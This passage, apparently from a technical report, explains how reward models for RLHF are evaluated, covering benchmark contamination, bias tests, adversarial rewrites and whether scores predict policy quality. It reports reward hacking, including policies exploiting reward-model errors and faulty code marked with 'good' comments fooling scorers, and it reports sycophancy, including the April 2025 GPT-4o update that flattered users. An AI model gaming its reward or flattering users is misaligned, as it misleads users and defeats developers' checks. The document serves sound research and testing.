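Skywork AI removed the affected Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained its models. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3, though both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing every pair with an overlapping prompt gave almost the same results. Liu and colleagues at Skywork suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench.

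The rise could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about half a point. There is also a good reason the overlap did little harm. The training data shared only the test's prompts, to which Llama had written new responses that another reward model had labelled. Training on the test's own responses and labels would be a much more serious problem, and the Skywork case gives no evidence about how much that would raise a score.

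Cleaning removed 4,957 pairs, but by Skywork's count 445 overlapping prompts remained. Liu and colleagues thought these were probably harmless. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) still describes the cleaned model's score as decontaminated. Ai2's *reward-bench* code includes a list of contaminated models for its leaderboard.

Benchmark developers have tried several ways to prevent leaks. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes some of its test items from the validation sections of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts and checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models, but those prompts are now public, so later models can train on them. Frick and colleagues have a more lasting solution for the preference part of PPE, because Chatbot Arena can supply new votes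 whenever the old set becomes outdated. Scores from different sets aren't directly comparable, however, so older reward models need retesting on each new set.

### Tuning to the benchmark

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its items, by trying many datasets and settings and keeping whichever scores best. After releasing their first models, Liu and colleagues at Skywork filtered their data further and added other samples, which raised their larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8. They decided not to release this version yet because they couldn't tell whether it was a better reward model or had merely overfitted to the benchmark.

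The models they did release had uneven results elsewhere. The table compares them with the best model in each set of published results.

| Benchmark | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| RMB | 69.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 61 | 56 | 69 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 84.1 |

Skywork AI's 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on RewardBench but 14th of 19 on RMB, well behind the company's smaller model. A first place on one benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank on another. Tuning to RewardBench could explain the gap, but so could the different skills the benchmarks test and RMB's use of labels from GPT-4.

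Malik and colleagues looked for the same problem by comparing many models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves without tuning to either version. They take this as a possible sign that other developers had been optimising for the original version. However, the other developers' models also differ from one another in more ways than models trained with the same code, which could weaken the match even if no one had tuned to the benchmark.

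Across 17 of the team's own models, the correlations between scores on RewardBench 2, RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 17 included some deliberately bad models, trained on reversed labels, one of which scored only 6 on RewardBench 2. Any reasonable test can separate a model like that from a good one, which pushes the correlations up. They are much weaker evidence that two benchmarks would agree on which of two good models is better, so they don't show that one benchmark is enough.

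### Who decides which response is right

Some benchmarks use labels from language models, so the labels can reflect those models' mistakes and preferences. For RMB, GPT-4 rated each response on a five-point scale, and Zhou and colleagues paired responses that had different ratings. Three people then compared the responses in 200 pairs, and GPT-4's labels matched their judgments on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

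Zhou and colleagues reply that RewardBench's labels did no better than RMB's on helpfulness, where they matched human judgments 74.8% of the time. RewardBench's labels did better on harmlessness, at 89.1%, but most of those pairs consist of a refusal and a harmful answer. RMB also includes pairs in which both responses are safe and the label depends on which one handles the request better, so more disagreement is to be expected.

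However, similar agreement with people doesn't rule out a bias towards particular models. GPT-4o came first on a test labelled by its predecessor, GPT-4, and agreement on a small sample can't show whether it did so because its judgements resemble GPT-4's.

RewardBench 2 reduces the risk by requiring GPT-4o and Claude to agree on factual errors. An error that both models miss can still get through, and dropping the items on which they disagreed probably removed some of the hardest ones. For the Focus subset, the team checked the method for producing off-topic responses but not every response, so a few of the "wrong" ones may be acceptable.

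PPE uses no language models as labellers. Its votes are noisy and reflect the preferences of one website's visitors, and its automatic checks can pass a response that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Frick and colleagues accept the noise in individual votes and rely on having many of them. They also object to planting errors in responses, as RM-Bench does, because artificial errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes. Malik and colleagues found some support for this while building the Factuality domain, where reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors that language models were told to make. The final version of the domain includes both kinds, because using only natural errors would have left too few items.

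### Prompts borrowed from other tests

RewardBench took many of its prompts from tests of language models, including AlpacaEval and MT Bench. RM-Bench used AlpacaEval and the mathematics test MATH, and PPE's correctness part comes entirely from five such tests. Reusing existing tests saves work and often provides reliable answers, but developers also use these tests to evaluate the finished policy. If a reward model and a policy both do well on MATH problems, a developer could mistake this for evidence that the reward model improves policies in general, when the match may hold only for MATH problems.

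Malik and colleagues looked for new prompts mainly to avoid testing reward models on prompts that are also used to evaluate the policy. Frick and colleagues instead let developers add any test with automatic checks, so a developer could choose one that wasn't used to evaluate the policy.

Borrowing also makes benchmarks less independent of one another. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, M-RewardBench and ReWordBench, which adds typing errors and paraphrases, all draw on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench. Good scores on all four show that a reward model can handle changes of style, language and wording, but on much the same questions. A developer who wants to check a RewardBench score would learn more from PPE's human votes, or from a few hundred comparisons on prompts from the product's users.

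## Tests for bias and exploitable errors

A reward model can do well on benchmarks and still have a fault that ruins a policy trained with it. A benchmark counts each mistake once, so a rare mistake barely lowers the average. But training favours whatever the reward model scores highest, so the policy can learn to produce the outputs it wrongly scores highly, making the rare mistake common.

Suppose one response in 200 has some feature, such as an invented quotation from an expert, that makes the reward model score it above everything else. About 1% of test pairs would include such a response, so the fault would lower measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of a test with 1,000 pairs. In best-of-64 sampling, however, at least one of the 64 responses has the feature 27% of the time, and the reward model then selects one that has it.

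At Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for *Helping or Herding?*. About 8% of the responses in that data used a particular list format. The share was about the same among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels weren't evidence that people liked lists. After RLHF, policies trained with three of the five reward models produced lists in roughly half of their responses.

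### Changing one feature at a time

The basic test for such a fault changes one feature of a response, keeps the quality the same, and measures how much the score changes. For example, a developer might bold the key words in an explanation of the moon landing. If bold versions score 0.5 higher on average, the reward model predicts that people would choose them over the plain versions about 62% of the time. In training, a bold response could then beat a plain one that deserved a slightly higher score.

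Many features of an answer are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. But a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may contain more useful information. A test for length bias therefore has to change the length while keeping the content the same.

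Length bias is easiest to test in mathematics, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which leads RewardBench 2. They compared a wrong solution to a school problem with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct one. The padding raised the average length from 171 words to 477.

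An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small network, did no better than chance with the short solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length and had overcorrected.

Human choices give a baseline for open-ended responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward model scores with human choices between two versions of a response, one of which had more of a feature such as length or jargon. Reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For added jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Retraining on edited pairs lowered the reward models' figures to 45.2% for length and about 23% for jargon but hardly changed their average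 RewardBench scores, so those scores alone would not have revealed the bias or the improvement.

*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids the artificial feel of edited text by using pairs of real responses. In each pair, the longer response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would therefore get a perfect score, so the test can't detect the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

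### Confident tone and agreement with the user

To test for a bias towards confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A reward model that can tell right from wrong should rank the answers in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models ranked the wrong answers incorrectly, preferring those without the hedge to those with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

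The test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, changes the prompt instead of the response. A user might ask when people first landed on the moon and add, "I think it was 1972." The correct answer is still 1969. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so adding one should not have changed its choice. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the answer the user suggested.

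| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

Ai2's model followed nearly all of the user's correct suggestions and more than half of the incorrect ones. DeBERTa switched away from the right answer on about 40% of questions even when the user had suggested that answer, so it isn't simply agreeing with the user. Almost any extra text may disrupt its scoring.

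These questions each have one right answer and a brief suggestion from the user, so they don't test for flattery or emotional support for bad decisions. They also test only one response of each kind, whereas a policy produces many. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a more thorough test, in which a language model writes 64 responses that endorse the misconception in each prompt and 64 that correct it. The test compares the two groups' average and highest scores. The highest scores matter because a few agreeable responses that score very well are enough for an optimiser to exploit. On a significant share of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average.

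### Rewriting without changing the meaning

A reward model should also keep its ranking when a change in wording leaves the meaning the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs and tested seven scalar reward models and three judges. They usually changed both responses in the same way so that neither gained an advantage.

The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes. The Skywork reward models are the versions retrained after Skywork AI removed overlapping prompts. The last column shows results for a 70-billion-parameter judge from the same company.

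| Change | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | Judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

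RewardBench's mathematics pairs have a flaw, because every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every wrong one has it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 23 points, so part of its original score evidently came from recognising the box.

For the last row, they added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct code and "good" to each line of the faulty code. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but all three models chose the faulty code more than half the time. The test is unfair by the standards of ordinary text, but the exploit is plausible because a policy that writes code could easily start adding comments that praise its code.

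The paraphrase results are less conclusive. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning or the quality, so some of that 16-point fall could be justified. A ranking test can also understate instability, because changes that left the ranking intact often moved the scores a great deal, and reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores.

Before the changes, one of the seven scalar models had the highest accuracy. It lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who chooses a model by its RewardBench rank may not get the most robust one.

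Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. With s for the human rating, the loss was:

loss = (score − s)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

On the Chat Hard pairs, the standard model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 54.1% when the text changed. The new model's fell less, from 66.4% to 57.7%, though it was less accurate on the original pairs. The training also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. In best-of-64 sampling, a language-model judge preferred the new model's choices to the standard model's up to 59% of the time.

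### Sound and hacked responses of equal length

Rewriting tests check for score changes that should not happen, while RewardHackBench tests whether bad responses score too well. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built the benchmark from 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a "hacked" one with a specific fault.

Most of the pairs, 784, concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound responses, starting from language-model drafts and existing legal tests. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound response to include one fault, such as a false claim of authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a conclusion changed to suit the user. Three law students reviewed the results. These hacked responses are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so length is a weak clue to which response is faulty. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench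 and cover off-topic answers and polished writing that hides errors.

Liu and colleagues tested eight scalar reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. The models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the held-out pairs. Size did not reliably predict performance, since the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9% and one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

The averages hide much larger failures in individual categories. GRM-Llama-3.2, another 3-billion-parameter model, came fourth with 74.2%. It chose the sound response in every pair of one reasoning category, but in only 21.4% of the pairs where the hacked response had lost its hedges. In law, a hedge can be part of the correct answer, for example when the outcome depends on the state or on facts the user hasn't given. This category has only 70 pairs, but 21.4% is too far below 50% to be explained by chance. The other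 models scored between 40.0% and 77.1% on the same pairs.

GRM-Llama-3.2's weakness would give a developer building a legal assistant good reason to reject it despite its respectable average, but the weakness might not matter for creative writing.

### Repairs and their side effects

Once a test has identified a bias, a developer can sometimes remove it without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues take pairs where the model prefers the hacked response and average the differences between the two responses' last hidden states. They then remove the resulting direction, which is associated with the fault, from the weights of the scoring layer, so that moving along it no longer raises the score.

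Removing the direction raised GRM-Llama-3.2's preference for sound responses from 46.5% to 82.9% across the targeted categories. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, the model's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% for chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% for mathematics, evidently because the change also removed something useful.

Fein and colleagues used a similar method, but subtracted the direction from the hidden state instead of the weights. This cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model and reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five models. It did not work for sycophancy, because any reduction in agreement with wrong suggestions made the model worse in another way, such as agreeing less with right ones.

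Correcting one bias can also push training towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so a policy that can no longer earn reward through length may exploit another feature. It cites evidence that two common corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. Developers should therefore repeat all the tests after each correction, including tests for the opposite bias.

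Labels can be biased even when the labeller has written principles to follow. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to labels from Google's Gemma, which was instructed to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted model rewarded it. This reward model adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, so the fault was visible as a positive weight on sycophancy, whereas an ordinary scalar model has no such labelled weight to inspect. The remedy was to refit the model with a rule that undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights.

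### Searching for misjudged responses

The tests described so far depend on someone suspecting a particular fault. An automated search can find faults that nobody has thought of. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduced one such method, REFORM, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. It uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

REFORM searches for clearly good responses that the reward model scores low and clearly bad responses that it scores high. To find good responses with low scores, it starts with a policy trained on human preferences, which should write mostly good text. At each token, it takes the policy's most probable choices and favours the one that lowers the reward model's score, while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score.

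REFORM then retrains the reward model on its mistakes:

1. It selects the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, where the model most confidently agrees with the label.
2. It writes a new version of each response in those pairs.
3. It keeps a version only if it reverses the ranking, so that a new good response scores below the old bad one, or a new bad response scores above the old good one.
4. It adds these to the training data with the correct labels and trains a new reward model.

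This enlarged the two training sets by about 10%. Pathmanathan and Huang then padded the test responses and misspelled, repeated or capitalised harmful words. Except for capitalisation, these changes reduced accuracy less in the retrained models than in the originals. Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement in robustness at 35–45%.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both changes could be due to chance. Under both PPO and DPO, policies trained with the new reward model wrote responses that Google's Gemini rated less harmful.

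REFORM's clearest advantage was in finding good responses with low scores. Simpler methods, such as random edits, worked about as well for finding bad responses with high scores. This limits REFORM's value as a defence against over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to produce bad responses that score highly. When a reward model underrates a good response, the policy misses a chance to learn from it but isn't trained towards anything harmful.

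The method also assumes that the starting policy determines whether a response is good, so some of the mistakes it reports may be responses that the reward model judged correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang used language models to check samples, and they suggest that developers could have people label the responses before retraining. They acknowledge that the search finds examples without explaining them, and that it can't find every fault.

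### Disagreement between reward models

Disagreement between reward models is another warning sign, and checking for it requires no new labels. A developer can train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but started from different random states, and see where their scores differ. The models should roughly agree where the training data makes clear how to score a response, but they may extrapolate differently where it doesn't.

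Suppose five reward models, with their scores on a common scale, score two explanations of the moon landing:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| B | 3.0, 0.4, 2.6, −0.2, 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.23 | 0.17 |

B has the higher mean score, but the models' scores for it vary widely. A developer could have a person read B, or train on the last column, which ranks A above B.

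Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models grew during RLHF, as the policy's responses moved away from the training data. Disagreement was greater between models built on separately pretrained networks than between models built on the same one. In tests on summaries, averaging the scores of five separately pretrained reward models also improved best-of-n sampling. The chosen summaries beat the supervised model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

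Pretraining each model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble that needs much less because it trains only several final layers on top of one shared network. These layers still gave different scores to the same responses. But they all take the same hidden state as input, so they probably share more of their errors than separately pretrained models do.

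Reward models that are pretrained separately still share many errors. The policy learned to write lists whether the reward came from a single model or the whole ensemble, and summaries doubled in length in both cases. The five models had learned from the same comparisons and extrapolated in the same direction, so they all overrated some of the same responses.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out in its average score but any shared bias remains, and training leads to the policy that best fits that bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to collect human comparisons, but the models can also share an error, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

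### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bias can get through the checks on a finished model, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

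OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable responses.

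A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.5 lower than an honest one, and the feedback signal scores it 1.0 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering response's combined score is 0.2 lower than the honest one's, but with weights of 60% and 40% it is 0.1 higher. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this reversal, so a developer needs to run the sycophancy test on the combined reward.

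Before release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour. It also did well in A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

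The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model for much the same thing. High reward scores and good A/B results were therefore not independent evidence that the responses had improved.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and let some users volunteer to try models early. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who welcomed OpenAI's account but called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

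OpenAI's account refers to "reward signals" without explaining whether the feedback signal came from a separate reward model or how much weight it had. It gives no accuracy figures for any reward model and no results from training without the new signal, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The failure may have come from a reward model that wrongly predicted what users wanted, or from one that accurately predicted which responses they would approve of. In the second case, testing accuracy on user feedback would not have revealed the problem, but directly comparing flattering and honest responses could have.

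## Whether the checks predict how the trained policy turns out

Accuracy figures, benchmark scores and bias tests all describe the reward model, but developers use them to predict how good a policy it will produce. The most direct way to test this prediction is to train copies of the same starting policy with different reward models, keep every other setting the same, and compare the trained policies. If a benchmark predicts policy quality well, reward models that score higher on it should tend to produce better policies.

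Researchers usually summarise the result as a correlation, which is negative if policies tend to get worse as benchmark scores rise.

### What the direct test costs

Malik and colleagues trained 17 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO to test RewardBench 2. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, whereas running the benchmark on a reward model of that size takes about eight minutes. Together the 17 runs used about 13,000 GPU-hours, more than 400 times as many as the team used to run the benchmark on 160 models.

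Larger policies cost far more. Frick, Li and colleagues estimate in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that training a language model against a judge or reward model costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Someone also has to compare the finished policies. The same team collected 12,190 human votes for free from visitors to a website. At the $2.50 per comparison assumed earlier, those votes would have cost about $30,000.

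These experiments are small because they are expensive. Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

Testing reward models with best-of-n sampling takes much less compute than training a policy with each one. The policy generates one set of responses, and each reward model only has to score them, so researchers can compare over a hundred reward models. But best-of-n sampling doesn't update the policy, so it leaves out the part of RLHF where over-optimisation causes most of its harm.

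### Human votes on nine policies

Frick and colleagues tested this directly in September 2024. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. The starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the team paired the model's highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a rejected response from a randomly chosen place in that model's ranking. They used the same random places for all nine models. They then trained one policy on each model's set of pairs with DPO.

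For six days, Chatbot Arena users compared these policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, without knowing which was which. The ratings in the table come from their votes, and a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. The last two columns show the reward models' accuracy on two parts of the team's benchmark, PPE: predicting human votes on hard prompts, and identifying the correct response in pairs with only one.

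| Reward model | Policy's rating | 95% interval | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1 | 60 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6 | 61 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – | – |
| Skywork, 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4 | 61 |
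| Skywork, 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3 | 61 |

Only the top four policies were clearly better than the starting one. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced a policy that people rated no better than the untrained Llama, while a reward model with 8 billion parameters raised the rating by 31 points.

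Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on correct answers predicted them less well, though mathematics was the most informative of its five subjects. Whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models in the same order as the voters had almost no predictive value. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model ranked them almost perfectly on hard prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95, yet it picked the winning response in only 56.6% of individual pairs and produced one of the weakest policies. A reward model's errors on single responses can cancel out when it averages over thousands of responses to rank language models, but DPO trains on the single responses, so those errors remain in its training data.

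A reward model's lowest scores were a slightly better predictor of the trained policy's performance than its average score. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six kinds of prompt on a common scale, and found that the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the lowest ones. They argue that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. That is plausible, but such a small rise means little with nine reward models. The team also compared a dozen measures across a dozen areas, so some would have correlated well by chance.

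RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the trained policies. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model led RewardBench in 2024, but the policy trained with it was rated slightly below the starting policy. All nine reward models scored near the top of the benchmark, where the remaining differences are small and may partly reflect tuning to it, so the correlation doesn't show that a higher score makes a reward model worse.

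Accuracy predicted the ratings partly because both reflected the same preferences for style. When the team adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlations with accuracy on correct answers did not change. On the hard prompts, a baseline that favours longer responses matched the human votes 59.8% of the time, more often than the 340-billion-parameter reward model did.

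The experiment also used only one starting policy and trained it with DPO. Each reward model scored only responses that Llama generated before this training, so training could not reinforce new responses that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might give different results.

### How well accuracy predicts best-of-n results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They calculated how well this policy would have done if each reward model had picked one response per prompt. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

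Factuality was the most predictive domain overall, and the mathematics domain was especially predictive for mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures the skills they cover.

The team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got so many of their 16 responses right that a reward model could improve little. A developer with a strong policy and easy prompts can therefore expect the benchmark to be less predictive than the 0.87 figure indicates.

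Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used gold reward models to measure true reward exactly. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a pool of about 112,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served once as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench pairs.

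They then optimised a policy against each reward model and measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

share of improvement = (gold score using the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score using the gold model − starting gold score)

If optimising against the gold model raises a policy's score from 0 to 2.0, and optimising the same starting policy against the proxy raises it to 1.2, then optimising against the proxy achieves 60% of the possible improvement.

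For best-of-n, this share had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy, but proxies with similar accuracy often had quite different shares. The team used an n of 1,280, which required nearly 35 million scored responses. That n corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.2, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

These reward models differed only in how many wrong labels they had learned from, a fault that should show up in their accuracy. Wen and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different amounts of data and, separately, reward models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy correlated much less strongly with best-of-n results among the models that differed in the amount of training data, possibly because their accuracies were so close together.

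### Why PPO results are harder to predict

With PPO and no KL penalty, the correlation in Wen and colleagues' main experiment fell from 0.75 to 0.64. They also took the rank, among the nine policies, of the one trained with the most accurate proxy, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 0.5 if the most accurate proxy always produced the second-best policy.

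A KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 with a coefficient of 0.10. But the main experiment had given 0.61 for the same reward models, also without a penalty, so randomness in training could explain differences of this size. The stronger penalties also made the most accurate proxy less likely to produce the best policy.

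Malik and colleagues did 17 PPO runs, all starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how they relate to that starting model and to the prompts used in the runs.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, built on Tulu 3, matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, built on Tulu 3, matching prompts | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
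| Two built on Tulu 3, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine good reward models in the first row, benchmark scores ranged over almost 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained with them ranged over only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark. All nine policies roughly matched one that Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data, which averages 60.3. The benchmark could identify a reward model bad enough to ruin training, but it didn't help in choosing among the others.

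Part of this flatness may come from how the team reported the results. For each reward model, they gave the best score from any point in training, across several settings. This is like stopping each run when its score peaked, so a reward model that was easy to over-optimise might look as good as one that wasn't.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. They were a poor match for the Tulu 3 policy even though Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 are both fine-tuned from the same base network. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. The best-of-16 results show that these reward models could judge the starting policy's responses well, so the problem must have arisen as training changed the policy.

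A single correlation across all the runs hides this pattern. Across the 17 published scores, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results correlate at about 0.72. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation is about −0.72, because the highest-scoring models came from the wrong lineage. Among the nine good, matched models, it is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models and such similar policies.

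The same difference between best-of-n and PPO appeared with RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, so the problem isn't limited to one benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model.

### Making a test set more predictive

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently predict results better when the test responses came from the policy to be trained. With responses from Llama 3 8B, the policy's starting model, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. With RewardBench's original responses, which came from many models, it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

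The quality of the two responses in a pair mattered more. The team ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from the bottom, and best predicted PPO results when they came from the top and the middle. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model more often has to compare good responses with very good ones. This counts against Meta's argument that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most, at least for long training runs.

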